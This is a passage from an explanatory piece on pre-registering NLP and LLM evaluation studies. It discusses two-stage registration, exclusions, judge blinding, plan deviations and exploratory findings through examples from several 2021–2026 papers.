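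In *Preregistering NLP Research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) found only four papers in the main archive for language research that mentioned pre-registration. They proposed questions for researchers to answer before starting a study. For an analysis of a system's errors, these include how the researchers will sample the outputs, how many judges they will use and whether they have a fixed list of error types. These questions do not cover whether the judges will know which system produced an output, so a team could answer them all and still use unblinded judges.

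*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) suggests registering in two stages. Before training, researchers record what they will predict, which data they will use, how they will measure success and which simpler models they will compare with theirs. They register again after choosing a final model but before running it on the test data.

The early stage is needed because researchers can make a problem easier without touching the test data. Hofman and colleagues give the example of predicting how often people will share a social media post. A model that predicts whether a post will be shared at least ten times can be almost 100% accurate, but always answering "no" would also be very accurate because few posts reach ten shares. On the same data, a model that predicts the number of shares explains only about 35% of the variation. In interviews,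 several machine-learning researchers tried the two-stage template on an example problem, and some might have overestimated their model's performance without it.

### Published evaluations and their plans

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether language models withhold from patients medical information that they would give to doctors. In 22 pairs of questions, a patient and a doctor asked about the same clinical problem. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 4 for missing information, and Gringras subtracted the doctor's score from the patient's.

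GPT-5.2's results show why exclusions belong in the plan. The model returned no text for 33.2% of the doctors' questions, almost always because it had reached the length limit. Counting these blanks as complete refusals made it seem to withhold more from doctors than from patients. Gringras left them out, as he had registered, and found a gap of 0.41 points in the other direction. This exclusion favoured his hypothesis, so readers would have had reason to distrust it if he had decided on it afterwards.

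The study departed from its plan elsewhere. Gringras had registered that he would not use pilot data in the main analyses, but he discloses that 540 of the 785 scores in one of them came from a pilot. He had also used pilot results to help decide which questions to keep, so reusing pilot data could exaggerate the effect if the same runs were used both to choose questions and to measure the effect.

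Registration did not blind the judges either. Both LLM judges had the reference answers, which they may have needed to notice what was missing. But one judge, Claude Opus 4.6, was also one of the models tested and scored its own answers. The average gap across the models was 0.38 points in its scores and 0.22 in those of the other judge, Gemini 3 Flash.

Researchers sometimes register the wrong plan. The OSF registration for *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* (2026) specifies 1,440 runs, but the paper reports 960, because the researchers uploaded an old draft by mistake and OSF does not allow changes. Their final plan, locked in their own code repository that day, specified 960 runs because a pilot suggested that about 90 per condition would be enough. They collected 240 per condition, so the reduction was probably harmless, but outsiders have to rely on the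 team's own repository to confirm that the final plan came first. The registration also preserves the team's incorrect prediction that its method would save money in one of three settings, when it did so in all three.

In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), "pre-registered" means that the researchers kept dated files in their own repository and registered nothing with a third party. They committed to a narrow prediction, that a tipping point would lie within 0.03 of 0.435. But private files are weaker evidence than a public registration, because a team could write several predictions and keep only the one that came true.

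*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) has a public registration, which the researchers filed after seeing some of one model's scores, as they disclosed at the time. The registration set a minimum agreement (a kappa of 0.7) for validating the study's LLM judge. Agreement fell below that minimum, and the study reported the failure, which readers could otherwise have overlooked.

### When new models overtake the plan

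A pre-registered plan can name a rule for choosing the AI model. This addresses the common objection that models change too fast for pre-registration, since a plan for one model may be out of date before the study is finished. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* registered 11 ways of running an analysis and committed to using the first eligible model released afterwards. That model was Grok 4.20, which came out six days later. For a registration on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026, the median wait would have been 10.3 days.

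Waiting for a new model also prevents a team from secretly running the whole experiment first and then registering the version that worked. This is possible with an existing language model, whereas the results of a clinical trial do not exist until patients have received the treatment.

The researchers tested this protection on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models looked for AI-written text among 100 peer reviews from 2020, before AI writing tools were widely available. In the other, they compared the calories in 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days. An analysis that produced a false effect on one model usually did not produce one on the next, in 17 of 23 cases (74%) for the reviews and 32 of 44 (73%) for the diaries.

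The change of model may explain little of the diary result. An analysis counted as showing an effect if it labelled the second day as lower in calories in at least 53% of pairs. With 100 pairs, coin tosses would meet that threshold about 31% of the time, and a second set of tosses would then miss it 69% of the time. If many of the false effects were luck, repeating the analysis on the old model with new diaries might have exposed them just as well.

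Registered reports are harder to schedule around model releases, because reviewers may take longer to approve a plan than companies take to replace a model. *Do large language models reproduce human context effects in consumer choice?*, a protocol for a registered report, therefore includes a plan to repeat the test on new models as they appear.

A different objection comes from Horton and colleagues (2023), who doubt that pre-registration is worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* responds that cheap, fast experiments make it easier to try many versions and report the best one. Other people can cheaply rerun the published version, but that won't reveal how many versions the team discarded.

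### Exploration and fresh data

Researchers also learn a lot from results they did not plan for. Van Miltenburg and colleagues quote the statisticians Gelman and Loken, who say they could never have come up with their own most important hypotheses in advance. Pre-registration still allows exploration, but researchers should label unplanned findings as exploratory and test them again on new data.

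Suppose the factory team notices that seven of its 12 matches involve ports. It can report the pattern as exploratory and register a prediction that the tool does better on ports. The coordinator then trains new copies with newly drawn cities. Rescoring the original 40 paragraphs would not test the prediction, because the team got the idea from them. The new copies also stop being a fair test if the team looks at the results, adjusts the tool and runs it on them again.

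Plans can also allow for some changes. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* gives the example of a rule that researchers will give the model 500 more tokens of context if its accuracy in a pilot is below 20%. This is still a commitment because the researchers set the rule before running the pilot.

### Vague plans and broken plans

Critics also say that many registered plans are too vague to constrain anyone. One study rated 300 psychology plans and concluded that many gave too little information, especially those using AsPredicted's template. Simonsohn (2024) disputes this in *A Hidden Confound in a Psych Methods Pre‑registrations Critique*, though he has a stake in the argument because he helped design AsPredicted. He shows that the worst-rated AsPredicted plan, which scored 8 out of 100, named the hypothesis, the outcome, the two conditions, the analysis and a sample of about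 130 people, but did not mention exclusions.

Simonsohn argues that a plan can leave out some details because readers can fill them in from the conventions of the field. For example, psychologists nearly always use the same significance threshold, so a plan need not state it. This argument is weaker for AI evaluations, which have no conventions for what an LLM judge's prompt says or how garbled outputs are handled. He also warns that people rarely read very long plans. The last of the four studies in *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) tests a language model tuned for questions about longevity, and the study's plan is 77,516 bytes long, probably over 10,000 words.

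A dishonest team can still register several plans privately and publish only the one that worked. This is riskier than it used to be because AsPredicted flags plans that closely resemble each other and OSF makes registrations public after an embargo.

Honest teams also break their plans, usually because something unexpected happens. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, the researchers committed to leaving the original file unedited even if they later found a mistake in a prediction or scoring rule. Readers can then compare what the team planned with what it did.

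*What Does a Harness Repair?* goes further in the plan for its fourth study, which makes every claim "descriptive only" if the researchers record any deviation. They recorded one, so the paper gives no verdict on any of that study's hypotheses. The rule is harsh because a trivial deviation has the same effect as a serious one, but it prevents the researchers from deciding afterwards which deviations matter.
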